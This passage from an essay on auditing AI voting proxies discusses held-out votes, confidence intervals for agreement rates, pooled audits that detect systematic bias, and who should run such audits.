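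Suppose people who can't correct their proxies expect them to vote as they would 75% of the time, and the proxies do so 70% of the time, while people who can make corrections expect 90% and get 78%. Corrections would have made the proxies 8 points more accurate but increased overtrust from 5 points to 12. If people whose corrections had no effect also expected 90%, that would suggest that the act of correcting, rather than any improvement in the votes, raised their trust.

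### Giving the principal an answer key

Jones and colleagues could tell students the right answers because physics questions have them. For a proxy, the right answer is the principal's own held-out vote, cast before the proxy's choice can influence her.

A service could send the worker one proposal in ten without the proxy's vote, record her vote, and then show her both votes. This might also make her better at catching other mistakes. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people monitored an automated engine display in a flight simulator. After doing the job by hand for ten minutes, they were substantially better at detecting later failures.

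The service should choose these proposals at random and count only the proxy's first attempt at each. If the worker uses a mismatch to correct her record, the service needs a new proposal to test the corrected proxy fairly.

A score also covers only the subjects tested. Lee and See advise designers to show users how a system's past performance depends on the situation, and Fell suggests limiting agents to actions for which they have demonstrated good alignment. If the worker's proxy has never been tested on a held-out vote about data centres, its notice should include that fact, and she could require the proxy to ask her before voting on them.

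Some checks need none of her time. The software could run the proxy on several rewordings of each proposal and, if the vote changes, give her the kind of warning Hall recommends. But a proxy can also cast the same wrong vote on every version. For example, Fell's agents might have supported slower car charging however he had worded it.

### How many matches are enough?

Suppose the worker casts ten held-out votes and her proxy matches nine. The obvious estimate of its agreement rate is 90%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to almost 100%. The lower end is the rate at which a proxy would match nine or more votes only 2.5% of the time:

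10 × 0.555⁹ × 0.445 + 0.555¹⁰ ≈ 0.025

| Matches | Agreement rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 56% to almost 100% |
| 20 of 25 | 80% | 59% to 93% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

Showing that a proxy is very reliable takes even more votes. Suppose she wants to rule out an error rate of 5% or more, with 95% confidence. A proxy that is wrong exactly 5% of the time matches n votes in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability is 0.051 for 58 votes and 0.048 for 59, so she needs 59 matches in a row. If the proxy makes one mistake, she needs 93 votes in total.

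Even a proxy that is right 98% of the time would fail this test about 70% of the time, because its probability of matching 59 votes in a row is 0.98⁵⁹ ≈ 0.30. At five minutes a vote, the test would take her nearly five hours, and the result would apply only to the mix of topics in those 59 proposals. She would need another 59 proposals on executive pay to be equally sure about that topic alone.

Other users' results can help her interpret a short test. Suppose a service has found that its proxies match 80% of votes on average, and that rates vary between users about as much as they would if each user had already seen 16 matches in 20 votes. If her proxy then matches nine out of ten, a better estimate combines the two:

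(16 + 9) / (20 + 10) ≈ 83%

She should therefore expect about 83%, not 90%. This adjustment works badly for someone with unusual views, because proxies tend to serve such people less well than average. The service could instead compare her with users whose views were about as uncommon and whose proxies had a similar amount of information.

### Errors that only an audit can reveal

Suppose 1,000 principals split evenly on a climate proposal, but the proxies of 20 supporters vote against it and the proxies of 130 opponents vote for it. The agreement rate is 85%, but 61% of the proxies' votes are in favour.

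No principal could discover this alone, because each of the 130 opponents would see one wrong vote and might blame something they said in the interview. Fell's participants likewise saw their own agent's answers but not that the other agents leaned the same way. An auditor could collect held-out votes from many users and compare the proxies' errors on each side.

An audit can also reveal whether proxies' answers vary less than their principals' do. If 1,000 people give widely different answers about how large a pay cut should be, and their proxies all choose something near the middle, many proxies are misrepresenting their principals even if the average is right. An auditor could also compare users whose proxies run on stronger models with those whose proxies run on weaker ones, which the people in Anthropic's market couldn't easily do themselves.

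Pooling keeps the work manageable. If 1,000 users each cast five held-out votes, at five minutes a vote, each user spends 25 minutes and the audit has 5,000 comparisons. For an agreement rate near 85%, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, or somewhat more because each person contributes several votes. The service should invite a random sample of users and pay them, since volunteers probably follow their proxies more closely than other users.

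The auditor can reuse the stored proposals after a model update without asking users to vote again, as long as users' votes on them never enter the preference records. The auditor still needs some new votes each year, in case people have changed their minds.

### Who should run the audits?

A proxy service has the data, but it also has a reason to publish a flattering score and could tune its proxies to the proposals in the test. A fund manager or company that runs its own shareholders' proxies may also care how those proxies vote. Fell's participants had a similar worry about agents supplied by energy companies.

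An outside auditor could prevent some of this by collecting the principals' votes first and keeping them secret until the proxies had voted. The auditor would mix the test proposals with ordinary ones so that the service couldn't treat them differently. The auditor would need the votes and perhaps some background facts, but not the preference records, which may contain details about people's health or politics.

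One possible auditor is the Collective Intelligence Project, the nonprofit behind *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. It is building a framework to test whether AI agents' actions reflect individual and collective preferences. Its survey of more than a thousand people in many countries suggests that no single auditor would satisfy everyone. Respondents in Asia tended to trust AI companies more than governments, while Europeans leaned toward public institutions and regulation.

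About eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if this makes them slower. Asking permission lets people stop a bad vote, but their approvals can't replace held-out votes in an audit, because people give them after seeing the proxy's proposed vote.

For shareholder votes, a regulator could require services to publish audited error rates by topic and by side, much as listed companies publish audited accounts. If a service chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor would have a reason to be lenient. The regulator could weaken that incentive by choosing the auditor itself and charging every proxy service a fee to fund the audits. The fee would add to the cost of proxies, whose main advantage for small investors is that they are supposed to be cheap.
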